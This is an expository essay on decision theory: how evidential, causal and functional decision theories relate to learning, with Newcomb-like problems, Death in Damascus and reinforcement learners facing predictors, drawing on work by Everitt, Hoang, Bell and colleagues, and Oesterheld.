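| Updateless CDT | Causal network that includes her decision rule | Her utility if somebody set her decision rule | A trial that assigns decision rules at random |
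| FDT | Network of logical dependence | Her utility if her decision function had a different output | Nobody knows |

The last row lists no data because nobody has worked out how to perform a logical intervention. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, for example, an engineer could tamper with one agent's machine and record the result, but no experiment can change the output of their shared program everywhere it runs while leaving the program the same.

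EDT seems to require the least knowledge, but the agent's records must come from agents who are similar to it in the right way. Suppose a disease has two equally common variants, and each responds only to a different drug. An expert who can tell the variants apart always prescribes the right drug, so all her patients recover. A novice who can't tell them apart reads her records and concludes that the chance of recovery is 100% with either drug. He prescribes the cheaper one, and half of his patients stay ill. His arithmetic was correct, but the records only cover drugs chosen by someone who knew the variant. An evidentialist would tell him to take this difference into account, which requires knowledge that isn't in the records.

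### One set of frequencies, three causal stories

CDT depends even more on information that the records leave out. Suppose that 10,000 people have faced a choice between two acts, and that half of them chose each. Some found the world in a good state and some in a bad one:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 4,950 people, $1,000,000 each | 50 people, $0 each |
| Act 2 | 50 people, $1,001,000 each | 4,950 people, $1,000 each |

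The good state is 99% likely given Act 1 and 1% likely given Act 2. At least three stories fit these figures.

In the predictor story, this is Newcomb's problem. Act 1 is taking only the opaque box, and the state is good if that box is full.

In the gene story, a gene protects people from a deadly disease and also makes them dislike a harmless pleasure. Act 1 is abstaining, and the good state is staying healthy. The pleasure is worth $1,000 and health is worth $1,000,000.

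In the vaccine story, Act 1 is giving up $1,000 for a vaccine. The state is again good if the person stays healthy, and the vaccine keeps her healthy.

EDT uses only the conditional probabilities, so it values Act 1 at $990,000 and Act 2 at $11,000 in all three stories. (In the gene story, an agent who noticed her own dislike of the pleasure would have evidence that isn't in the table, and EDT might then recommend Act 2, as in the tickle defence.)

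To apply CDT, the agent needs to know how probable the good state would be if someone set the act. In the predictor and gene stories, the act doesn't influence the state, so this probability is the overall frequency of the good state, 50%. CDT therefore values Act 1 at $500,000 and Act 2 at $501,000, and recommends Act 2. In the vaccine story, the act does influence the state, so CDT uses 99% for Act 1 and 1% for Act 2, gives the same values as EDT, and recommends Act 1.

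| Story | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 1 |
| Gene | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 2 |
| Vaccine | Act 1 | Act 1 | Act 1 |

More records of the same kind would not help the agent work out which story she is in. She can calculate the joint probability of Act 1 and the good state as P(act) × P(state | act), which suits a diagram with an arrow from the act to the state, as P(state) × P(act | state), which suits the reverse arrow, or as an average over a hidden cause of both. The result is 0.495 each time, so every record is equally probable under all three stories. CDT's recommendation therefore comes from the causal structure the storyteller stipulates.

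FDT also needs the problem to stipulate whether the state depends on what the agent's decision function outputs. The predictor and gene stories have the same causal diagram, in which something hidden influences both the act and the state. FDT gives different advice in the two stories because the predictor's forecast depends on that output and the gene does not. The agent could not learn this difference from the records or the causal diagram.

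A causal theorist will see nothing wrong here. The stories differ in what the agent can bring about, so the agent would be foolish to treat the gene like the vaccine just because the figures match. Medical researchers constantly face the problem that correlations don't settle what causes what, and they respond by running a trial, not by concluding that causes are irrelevant to treatment.

### Whether a choice counts as an experiment

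In a trial, the experimenter decides who performs which act, for example by tossing a coin for each person. This would separate the gene story from the vaccine story, because a gene has no influence on the coin. The result with a predictor depends on what it can foresee:

| | Good state after assignment to Act 1 | Good state after assignment to Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | 50% | 50% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 1% |
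| Predictor that can't foresee the assignment | 50% | 50% |
| Predictor that foresees it with 99% accuracy | 99% | 1% |
| Predictor that leaves the box empty for anyone who uses a coin | 0% | 0% |

Nozick's predictor is like the one in the last row. Everyone in such a trial would find the opaque box empty, so the trial would provide no evidence about what happens to people who choose for themselves.

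MacDermott and colleagues say the experimenter must assign the acts from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen the intervention. Such a trial would give the probabilities that CDT requires. But to design one, the experimenter must already know what the predictor can foresee, which is part of what the agent was trying to learn.

An agent on her own has no outside experimenter, only her own choices. In Newcomb's problem these choices are not interventions, because they have a cause that the predictor has examined, and the problem depends on that. One could argue that they are as good as interventions, since what she does is up to her when she deliberates, and the do-operator represents her act this way by removing the arrows that lead into it. But if she mistook her choices for interventions and met the predictor often enough, she would conclude that leaving the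 $1,000 behind puts $1 million in the other box.

Kosoy argues that if CDT is about physical causation, an agent's choice of its own acts can't count as an intervention. The usual methods for inferring causes from data then don't help the agent unless it has some special power to set any variable from outside, and she thinks nothing justifies assuming that it does. She wonders what kind of learning agent, if any, would correspond to CDT.

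*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that revises its causal models as it learns. The paper defines an action as an intervention on certain variables together with a list of variables to observe. The agent's acts are therefore interventions by definition, and it doesn't have to find out whether they are. This is a reasonable assumption for an agent that nobody is predicting.

### What defenders can say for leaving learning out

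Defenders can answer much of this. Both theories take the agent's credences as given, however uncertain, so neither requires her to *know* anything. Lewis's version of CDT averages over dependency hypotheses to account for such uncertainty.

Suppose that an agent with the records above is unsure whether she is in the gene story or the vaccine story, and let c be her credence in the vaccine. If the vaccine story is true, Act 1 is better by $979,000, and if the gene story is true, Act 2 is better by $1,000. Under CDT, Act 1 is therefore better on average by

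$979,000 × c − $1,000 × (1 − c)

which is positive whenever c is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. An agent who gives the vaccine story a credence of only 1% should choose Act 1.

This is a good answer to the charge that the theories assume the agent knows how the world works. But the same calculation applies to Newcomb's problem, with some unknown form of influence in place of the vaccine. Under CDT, an agent should take one box if she gives slightly more than 0.1% credence to her choice affecting what is in the box and thinks it would do so with 99% reliability. CDT recommends two-boxing only because the story rules out that small doubt. A defender can reply that this is how thought experiments work, and that CDT gives the right answer with or without the doubt.

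The agent can then learn by Bayesian updating. Suppose the agent in the gene or vaccine story hears about ten people who took Act 1 because of a coin toss and all stayed healthy. Each case is 1.98 times as probable if the vaccine works (99% against 50%), so the ten cases multiply the odds by about 926 and raise a 1% credence in the vaccine to about 90%. Ordinary records would leave the credence at 1% because they are equally probable under both stories, but no other method of learning could do better with the same evidence.

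Defenders of the theories can reply that leaving out learning is a sensible division of labor. Epistemology covers what the agent should believe, and decision theory covers what she should do given those beliefs. A theory of choice need not include a theory of learning, just as adding a theory of friction would not improve the law of falling bodies. This fits the view that EDT and CDT are standards for judging choices given an agent's beliefs, however she got them. According to *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment*, many people have remarked that academic decision theorists and those on the forum LessWrong are attempting different things. Kosoy may simply want a theory with a different subject from that of EDT and CDT.

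The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms in the 1950s, meant it to apply only to what he called "small worlds", in which the agent distinguishes no more states and consequences than the decision requires. He admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering everything that might follow from it. Newcomb's problem, with two acts and two states, is nearly the smallest possible world of this kind.

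Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that Savage's formula takes as given a probability for each outcome under each act. In Newcomb's problem, it isn't clear what these probabilities should be. Using conditional probabilities gives EDT, and using probabilities under an intervention gives CDT. Whoever describes the small world has to choose between them, and that choice already settles whether the agent should act evidentially or causally.

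### When the agent's own acts are the data

Separating learning from deciding works well for someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella. She can learn about the weather before she decides, because the rain doesn't depend on what she decides or believes. In a Newcomb-like problem, some of the agent's evidence comes from her own acts, and the predictor bases its forecast on how she makes decisions, so learning and deciding affect each other.

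One difficulty is that the agent learns about an act by performing it. Suppose she plays Newcomb's game 1,000 times and takes one box in 999 of them. Her credence that the box is full rests on 999 cases given one-boxing, but on a single case given two-boxing. If she never takes both boxes, she has no cases of two-boxing at all, and once she is certain that she never will, the conditional probability that EDT needs is undefined. The accuracy of her beliefs therefore depends on how she chooses. Similarly, the agent who feared cosmic rays took the $1 because she expected to, and taking it confirmed her expectation.

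Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows that much depends on where the agent's credences come from. He quotes Levinstein and Soares, who assume that the agent "comes equipped" with a credence function, and objects that decision theorists rarely explain how such credences relate to reality. He therefore adds two variables to the causal diagram, one for the agent's model of the world and one for the decision theory she follows. He then asks which theory a policymaker should spread through a population to make people best off on average.

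Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure under two assumptions. Each person's model must be correct in the respects that matter for the theory she follows, and the theory that people follow must affect their utility only through their acts. What he calls personal decision theory does even better. In this theory, each agent considers how an act would affect her in particular instead of the average member of the population.

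A predictor that can detect which theory people follow violates the assumption about acts. Suppose that switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing. With $1,000 in one box and up to $1,000,000 in the other, EDT does better if that probability rises by more than 0.1 percentage points, even though everyone's model is still correct.

Sjölander also notices a "touch of circularity" in EDT. An EDT agent chooses by comparing how well people do after each act, but who performs each act depends on how people choose. He replies that the agents' model exists first and that their behavior may then turn out to match it. This is coherent, but it makes the match hard to explain by learning. With correct models, everyone who follows EDT in his setting makes the same choice. If the whole population follows EDT, nobody performs the other act, so there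 are no results to compare with anyone's beliefs about it.

A second difficulty is that the predictor's model of the agent makes her part of the world she is trying to learn about. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) is about such agents, who must also reason about themselves as physical objects. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy contrasts them with the classical reinforcement learning agent, which has input and output channels but no physical location. Kosoy connects being part of the world with the failure of realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent can consider.

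Someone who wants only a standard of rational choice can accept all of this, because EDT and CDT each imply which act is best given an agent's credences about the boxes, however she got them. But a model of agency should describe an agent that could exist, and such an agent gets her credences partly by acting. Kosoy's objection about form is the hardest for a defender of CDT to answer, because an agent can learn by updating which of her hypotheses is right only if they predict different observations.

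### Evidential and causal agents that act more than once

Everitt and colleagues bring EDT and CDT closer to learning by letting the agent act repeatedly. At each step she chooses an act and then receives a *percept*, an observation that has some utility for her. A hidden state of the environment can influence both her percepts and her acts, as the gene did. She wants the highest total utility over a fixed lifetime, and she plans for the choices she will later want to make.

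All the agents they describe treat past acts and percepts, written h, as evidence about the hidden state s. They differ in how they treat an act a that they are still considering:

| Version | Probability of the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(s given h and a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(s given h and the whole plan for the rest of her life) |
| Causal | P(s given h) |

EDT has two versions because an agent can treat either her next act or her whole plan as evidence. CDT has only one because, as Everitt and colleagues prove, intervening on the whole plan gives the same predictions as intervening on the next act. The predictions match because an agent who treats her future acts as interventions gets no evidence from them.

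The main example replaces the smoking lesion with a parasite. The parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant effects, but petting a kitten doesn't cause infection. Before she has any chance of meeting a kitten, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it.

The policy-evidential agent expects that she would not pet a kitten if she met one. She treats this plan as evidence that she has no parasite, so she doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat a plan about a kitten she hasn't met as evidence, so she sees the doctor. If she later meets a kitten, she still doesn't pet it. The causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

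Everitt and colleagues also extend Newcomb's problem. In one variant, the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost her another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. In another, she can look into the opaque box before choosing. The verdicts are:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| With a contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
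| With a chance to look | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Parasite | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Parasite with a doctor | Sees doctor, doesn't pet | Doesn't see doctor, doesn't pet | Sees doctor, pets |

The causal agent signs the contract only if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. If the predictor is 99% accurate, signing is worth about $690,000 to her, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes without a contract.

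These agents learn only about the hidden state. They start with the rest of the model, including how the hidden state influences their own acts. Everitt and colleagues assume that this model is accurate in every way that matters, saying that they are interested in planning, not in problems caused by poor modeling.

They also prove a result that supports Kosoy's charge about form. Anyone can rewrite a model with many hidden states as a model with only one by treating the uncertainty about the hidden state as chance in how the environment responds. This leaves the probability of every sequence of acts and percepts unchanged. In the rewritten model of Newcomb's problem, when the agent chooses, there is not yet a fact about whether the box is full. The box turns out to contain $1 million 99% of the time after one-boxing and 1% of the time after two-boxing.

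Each evidential agent behaves the same way under both models. The causal agent takes both boxes under the original model and one box under the rewritten one, because with a single hidden state she always agrees with the action-evidential agent. The rewriting turns the predictor story into something like the vaccine story. An agent with only her own history to go on could never tell which model was right, so the modeler has to decide for her. Everitt and colleagues say that how to do this is an open question.

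A causal theorist can reply that there is a fact about the box, whether or not the agent's history reveals it. For example, the rewritten model would not correctly describe a variant in which the agent opens the box before choosing. This reply is fair for Newcomb's problem, where we are told when the money went in, but it helps less when an agent has to work out from her percepts whether there is a box.

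*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on the action-evidential version, partly for this kind of reason. Its agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, and it updates them on its own acts as well as its percepts, whereas a CDT agent would update them only on its percepts. The evidential version gives such agents more ways to cooperate, and it suits current machine learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions.

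### A believer and a decider in one agent

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) splits an agent, Alice, into a system that forms beliefs, Emma, and one that makes decisions, Dan. Emma follows only the laws of probability, so she judges each decision by the reward she expects given that Dan makes it, as EDT does. She must always be slightly unsure what Dan will do, because otherwise some of these expectations would be undefined.

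Hoang's predictor, Omega, has all of Emma's data and more, and it began with the same prior, meaning the credences it had before any data. It works out a probability that Dan will one-box and then fills the opaque box with that same probability. Let p be Emma's credence that Dan will one-box. She doesn't know what probability Omega has arrived at. Her best guess is p, and the variance σ² measures how far she expects Omega's figure to be from it. Hoang shows that

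P(full | one-box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | two-box) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

With $1,000 in the transparent box and $1,000,000 at stake in the opaque one, Emma prefers one-boxing if and only if

σ² / (p(1 − p)) ≥ 1,000 / 1,000,000

The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of Dan's decision as Emma sees it. The left-hand side is therefore the share of her uncertainty about Dan that she expects Omega to have eliminated, and a share of 0.1% is enough for her to prefer one-boxing. Suppose p is 50%. If Emma thinks Omega's figure is equally likely to be 48% or 52%, the share is 0.16% and she prefers one-boxing. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 49% or 51%, the share is 0.04% and she prefers two-boxing.

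If Omega knows nothing about Dan that Emma doesn't, the share is zero. Emma then prefers two-boxing, as Bermúdez thought a well-informed agent would. Hoang concludes that the problem is about how much better an observer can predict Alice than she can predict herself.

Hoang also proves that keeping the two systems separate doesn't make them independent. Suppose Dan must pick one of ten boxes, and Omega knows how likely Emma thinks he is to pick each one. Her ten credences add up to 100%, so at least one is 10% or less. Omega puts the prize in the first box to which she gives a 10% chance or less. Emma can work out where the prize is, but she is at least 90% sure that Dan will pick a different box. Telling him wouldn't help, because if Omega foresaw that she would tell him, it would also foresee her new confidence in that box and put the prize elsewhere.

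So no design for Dan can guarantee that Emma will expect him to choose well. Hoang infers that choosing what looks best by one's own conditional expectations is a property an agent sometimes has, not a procedure it can always follow. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, avoids this result only because its environment can't respond to its uncertainty about its own decisions.

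Emma still has to start with a prior and beliefs about how much Omega knows, and her preference in Newcomb's problem depends on them. She could learn how accurate Omega is by meeting it many times. But if Dan took one box every time, she would never see what Omega does when it expects him to take both.

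## What learning agents do when the problem is repeated

An agent that plays Newcomb's game repeatedly, and occasionally tries the choice it doesn't favor, can learn how much money each choice yields without any prior knowledge of the predictor. Whether it learns to take one box or two depends on exactly what the predictor predicts.

### A learner that keeps averages

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to choose from the rewards their earlier acts brought. One of the simplest reinforcement learners keeps an average, for each act, of the rewards that have followed it. In most rounds it takes the act with the higher average. In a small share of rounds, picked at random, it explores by taking the other act. When an act brings a reward r for the nth time, the learner updates that act's average:

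new average = old average + (r − old average) / n

It has no credences about the boxes and no causal diagram.

Suppose the predictor forecasts the act itself and is right 99% of the time, even when the learner explores. The learner begins by taking both boxes and explores in one round out of 50. Its average payoff for two-boxing settles near $11,000. When it first explores, the predictor has very probably foreseen this, so the learner finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box. One-boxing now has the higher average and becomes the usual choice, and the learner takes both boxes only when it explores. Over many rounds, the averages approach $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, which are also the expected values under EDT, calculated from the description of the problem.

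Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a game of this kind. An underwater robot decides whether to repair a leaking oil well, and its costs depend on a prediction:

| | "Repair" predicted | "No repair" predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| No repair | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Leaving the leak alone is cheaper by 1,000 in both columns, so it corresponds to two-boxing. But repairing is cheaper on average if the prediction matches the robot's choice more than 75% of the time. Meyer and colleagues varied the accuracy and let the learners play 10,000 rounds at a time, exploring in 10% of them. A learner that averaged its rewards switched from leaving the leak to repairing it at about 75%. Another learner, using a standard algorithm that gives recent rewards more weight, also switched, but it chose more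 or less at random near the threshold. The learners came to leave the leak alone in a prisoner's dilemma with the same costs, where the other player's probability of cooperating was fixed, so their own choices gave no evidence about the other player's.

Kosoy says that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm learns to one-box in repeated Newcomb, and she thinks this blurs the line between CDT and EDT. Researchers usually model a reinforcement learner's world as a chain in which each act affects only what comes later. Although this resembles the diagram a causal theorist would use to justify taking both boxes, the learner takes one because it sees what was in the box only after it acts, and in its data a full box follows one-boxing as reliably as good health followed vaccination in the last section. An algorithm that infers causes from such data will count the predictor's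 foresight as an effect of the act.

A causal theorist can answer that this algorithm has made a mistake about causation, and that CDT gives bad advice to anyone with false causal beliefs, but the averaging learner has no causal beliefs. EDT seems to describe it better, because the average reward after an act is an estimate of the expected reward given that act. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent follows EDT if it does whatever has brought high rewards in past problems of a similar structure, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld says the result is trivial to prove but often surprises people.

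The match with EDT also depends on where the rewards come from. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer. If the overseer sees how much money was in the boxes, she can score the agent by that, and her views on decision theory make no difference. If the winnings instead go into a fund she can't observe, she has to estimate them from the agent's act. One-boxing gets the higher score if she estimates them as EDT does, but if she estimates them as CDT does, two-boxing always scores $1,000 more, and the averaging learner would come to take both boxes even though the predictor foresees every act.

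### A predictor that reads the policy

A predictor that has studied the learner's program might know that the learner takes one box with probability 98% without knowing what it will do today. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems of this kind, in which rewards can depend directly on the learner's policy as well as on its act. In Newcomb's problem the learner always faces the same situation, so its policy is just a probability p of taking one box.

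In their version the transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. It is as if the predictor ran the program once for itself and filled the box if that run chose one box. One-boxing then brings 10p on average and two-boxing brings 10p + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 under every policy. But the agent takes one box with probability p and both with probability 1 − p, so its policy earns

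p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 10p² + 10p + 5 − 10p² − 5p = 5 + 5p

which is highest when p is 1.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

(The values for acts that the policy never takes are what the agent would get if it took them anyway.)

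Suppose the agent raises p by 10 percentage points. It leaves the 5 behind in an extra 10% of rounds, losing 0.5 a round on average, and finds the opaque box full in an extra 10% of rounds, gaining 1 a round on average. A comparison of the two acts under a fixed policy includes the loss but not the gain, because the box is full equally often whichever act the agent takes.

The learner learns opposite lessons in the two games because the predictors differ. The predictor of acts foresees the exploratory rounds, so when a one-boxer tries two-boxing, it finds the opaque box empty. The predictor that reads the policy doesn't foresee which rounds will be exploratory, so the same one-boxer usually finds the box full and collects 15. Exploring resembles the trials in the last section, where the result depended on whether the predictor could foresee the coin.

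The same difference explains why an evidentialist could give either answer here. If an agent already knows her policy, today's act gives her no evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as Eells thought it would for anyone who knew her own beliefs and desires. If she is choosing which policy to have, EDT recommends one-boxing with certainty, because she would expect the highest payoff on learning that she had that policy.

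In most philosophers' versions, the predictor predicts acts with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that a standard reinforcement learning model covers that case, because each act then has its own fixed chances of reward. They think their version is more realistic for computer programs, which can behave randomly from day to day while anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities.

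Their example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers let it pick a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which it picked and treat it the same either way, so the makers would probably find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to be worth the longer journeys. If they then sold thousands of cars that always drove carefully, people would learn to cut in front of them, which would make journeys longer than in the experiment and remove some of the safety benefit. The experiment did not show this because it compared acts while the policy, and everyone's expectations of it, stayed the same.

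### Which policies a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues work out what learners do in such problems by applying the philosophical idea of ratifiability to policies. A policy is ratifiable if every act that an agent with that policy ever takes is among the best acts for that agent. In their version of Newcomb's problem, as in the original, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time.

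They prove that a learner that assigns values to acts can converge only to a ratifiable policy, given two conditions. In the long run, it must almost always take an act with nearly the highest estimated value, and if its policy converges, its estimates must become accurate for that policy. The standard learning algorithms meet the second condition if they keep exploring, use suitable learning rates and receive rewards that vary continuously with the policy. If the learner converged to a policy under which another act was better, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would switch to that act. So no learner of this kind can converge to one-boxing, even though one-boxing earns twice as much.

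A learner that stops exploring can converge to more policies than one that keeps exploring. It never learns the payoffs of acts it has given up, so convergence requires only that the acts it still takes be equally good. A policy that always takes the same act meets this condition automatically, so the learner can end up one-boxing forever without learning that a single deviation would yield a payoff of 15.

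A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary continuously with the policy, meaning that a tiny change in the agent's probabilities never makes the rewards jump. Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic, because a predictor can always estimate the probabilities by running the program many times. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. For example, suppose Death goes to Damascus if the man is at least 50% likely to be there, and otherwise to Aleppo. Whatever the man's probabilities are, Death goes to a city the man might choose, and the man would do better in the other city, so no policy is ratifiable.

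A ratifiable policy can still be a bad one. In a symmetric game against an opponent who uses the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to defect. In a coordination game, two players might get 2 each if they both choose a, 1 each if they both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing b is ratifiable in this game, so a learner can end up with half the payoff it could have had.

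A learner might also never settle, and in Newcomb's problem this can be an advantage. Suppose the averaging learner has been one-boxing for a long time, and its average payoff is about 10 for one-boxing and just under 10 for two-boxing. It explores by taking both boxes, finds the opaque one full and gets 15, which raises its average for two-boxing above 10. Two-boxing is now its usual choice, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The learner then gets only 5, its average for two-boxing falls back to just under 10, and it returns to one-boxing. If it explores in 1% of rounds, it takes both boxes in about 2% of rounds and earns nearly 10 a round.

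This learner does well because its average for two-boxing is wrong. The average mixes rewards of 15 and 5 from two different policies and isn't accurate for either. A learner that begins by two-boxing gets only 5 a round, finds the box empty whenever it tries one-boxing, and has no reason to change.

The example is consistent with the theorem, since the policy never converges. It also fits another result that Bell and colleagues prove: if a learner of this type takes two acts in steady proportions in the long run, always taking one must earn as much as always taking the other. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so if the proportions settle, the learner must take the same act in nearly all rounds.

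### Experiments with learners that keep moving

The type of learner matters too, as Death in Damascus shows. In this problem, a man survives only if Death expects him in the other city. When Death reads the man's policy, going to each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. The averaging learner can't adopt this policy, because the learner strongly favors one act at any given moment. If it keeps exploring, but less and less often, its policy can never converge.

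A softmax learner can mix. It takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(estimated value / temperature). At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and as the temperature falls it increasingly prefers the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which surviving is worth 10, meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0 and meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability q, the two cities are worth

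Aleppo: 5q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 5q

Damascus: 10q

These are equal when q is 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and again the best one. It earns about 6.7, while always going to Aleppo earns 5. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 simulations for each of many cooling speeds and counted a run as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. The learners reliably found this mixture when the temperature fell slowly enough.

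Slow cooling isn't always sufficient. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each act a third of the time. A softmax learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away from it again, and they prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

Bell and colleagues found similar behavior in a much more natural game, Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors. The opponent picks each move with the same probabilities as the learner, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The softmax learner's probability of playing rock kept swinging in all five runs they plotted. An averaging learner that explored in 1% of rounds favored one move, then another, for longer and longer stretches. They suspect, but haven't proved, that neither learner can converge here, and that even the long-run proportions of the averaging learner's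 moves never settle.

A learner that converged in this game would lose far more than one that kept wandering. Wins and losses are equally likely under any policy, so each policy earns −9 times its probability of winning. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns −3 a round. A player who always chose rock would draw every time and earn 0. The wandering averaging learner nearly always makes whichever move it currently favors, so it loses only about 0.09 a round. Convergence is a poor measure of success when the world responds to the policy, because the policies that learners can converge to may be much worse than the ones they pass through.

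### Learners that assign values to whole policies

A learner can keep an average payoff for each policy it tries, rather than for each act. In the policy-reading version of Newcomb's problem, it might one-box with probability 0%, 50% and 100% for a long stretch each. Its averages would approach 5, 7.5 and 10, and it would choose to one-box every time. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier writers on learning in Newcomb-like problems mostly assumed a learner like this and showed that it eventually adopts the policy with the highest expected utility under EDT.

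Evolution can also produce one-boxing, without any individual learning. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) imagine a population of predictors and a population of people they predict, who meet at random. The predictors can see which of two types a person is. One type takes its own predictability into account when calculating expected utility and one-boxes, while the other ignores it and two-boxes. Evolution favors the one-boxers because predictors treat them better throughout their lives. In the published version, Albert and Heiner (2003) add a causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. A causal theorist can agree, because a person's type influences what the predictor does, just as it does when an engineer builds a one-boxer before the predictor inspects it.

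*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a recent test of an agent that evaluates whole policies. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent one holds 1. The predictor reads the policy with accuracy a, from 50% (guessing) to 100%, and fills the opaque box with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a), where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. Switching from certain two-boxing to certain one-boxing raises the expected reward from the opaque box by 10(2a − 1) but gives up the 1 in the transparent box, so one-boxing is better when a is above 55%. In the simulations, the agent switched at that point. But it already had the reward table and the predictor's accuracy, and only had to compare the policies on its list. The test therefore confirms the undisputed point that choosing among policies gives the right answer once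 the agent has a correct model, but leaves open how an agent would learn that model.

Learning about policies directly takes a lot of experience because there are so many of them. An agent with two acts in each of ten situations needs 20 averages to evaluate its acts, but it has 1,024 policies even if it never randomizes, and it must follow each one long enough to judge it. Bell and colleagues mention newer methods that learn a function from policies to expected rewards, so that experience with one policy can inform the estimates for others. These methods would in principle avoid the problems of learners that value acts, but Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen how practical they are.

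The learner must also test its policies fairly. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward, and the lists alternate between {0.1, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}. Policy A picks the highest number. Policy B picks the lowest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the highest number. If the learner tests A only on the low lists and B only on the high ones, it records 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and wrongly concludes that B is better. Testing at random would solve this if nothing in the environment could foresee the random choices, but that is a substantial assumption when the environment contains a predictor.

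### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take this last example from their own argument that the law of effect is too simple. They propose a standard of rationality for learners with limited computing power, who can't work out everything that follows from what they know. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is any rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for taking it. The agent counts as rational if it meets two requirements:

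- In the long run, its estimates are not on average higher than the rewards it actually gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The promises keep a policy from being penalized for an unfair test. Policy A can promise 0.4 on the low lists and 0.9 on the high ones, so a result of 0.4 on a low list doesn't count against it.

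To show that such agents are possible, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives small allowances, which shrink over time but add up without limit, so that none is excluded forever after a run of bad luck.

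In repeated Newcomb with an infallible predictor of acts, a learning agent gets $1,000,000 whenever it tests the hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000" (with dollars rescaled to fit the range from 0 to 1). The agent therefore can't keep estimating its reward at less than $1,000,000, and it also can't keep estimating more than it earns. So it must earn $1,000,000 on average in the long run, which it can do only by one-boxing in all but a vanishing share of rounds. By the same argument, an agent whose exact copy always makes the same choice learns to cooperate with that copy.

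Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an option is guaranteed to pay at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, and the agent has enough computing power to identify the option and the amount, the agent will earn at least that amount on average in the long run. This protects it from swindles like the one with the seller's boxes. In a simplified version, a safe option always pays 0.5, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 if it doesn't. The risky option therefore pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the 0.5.

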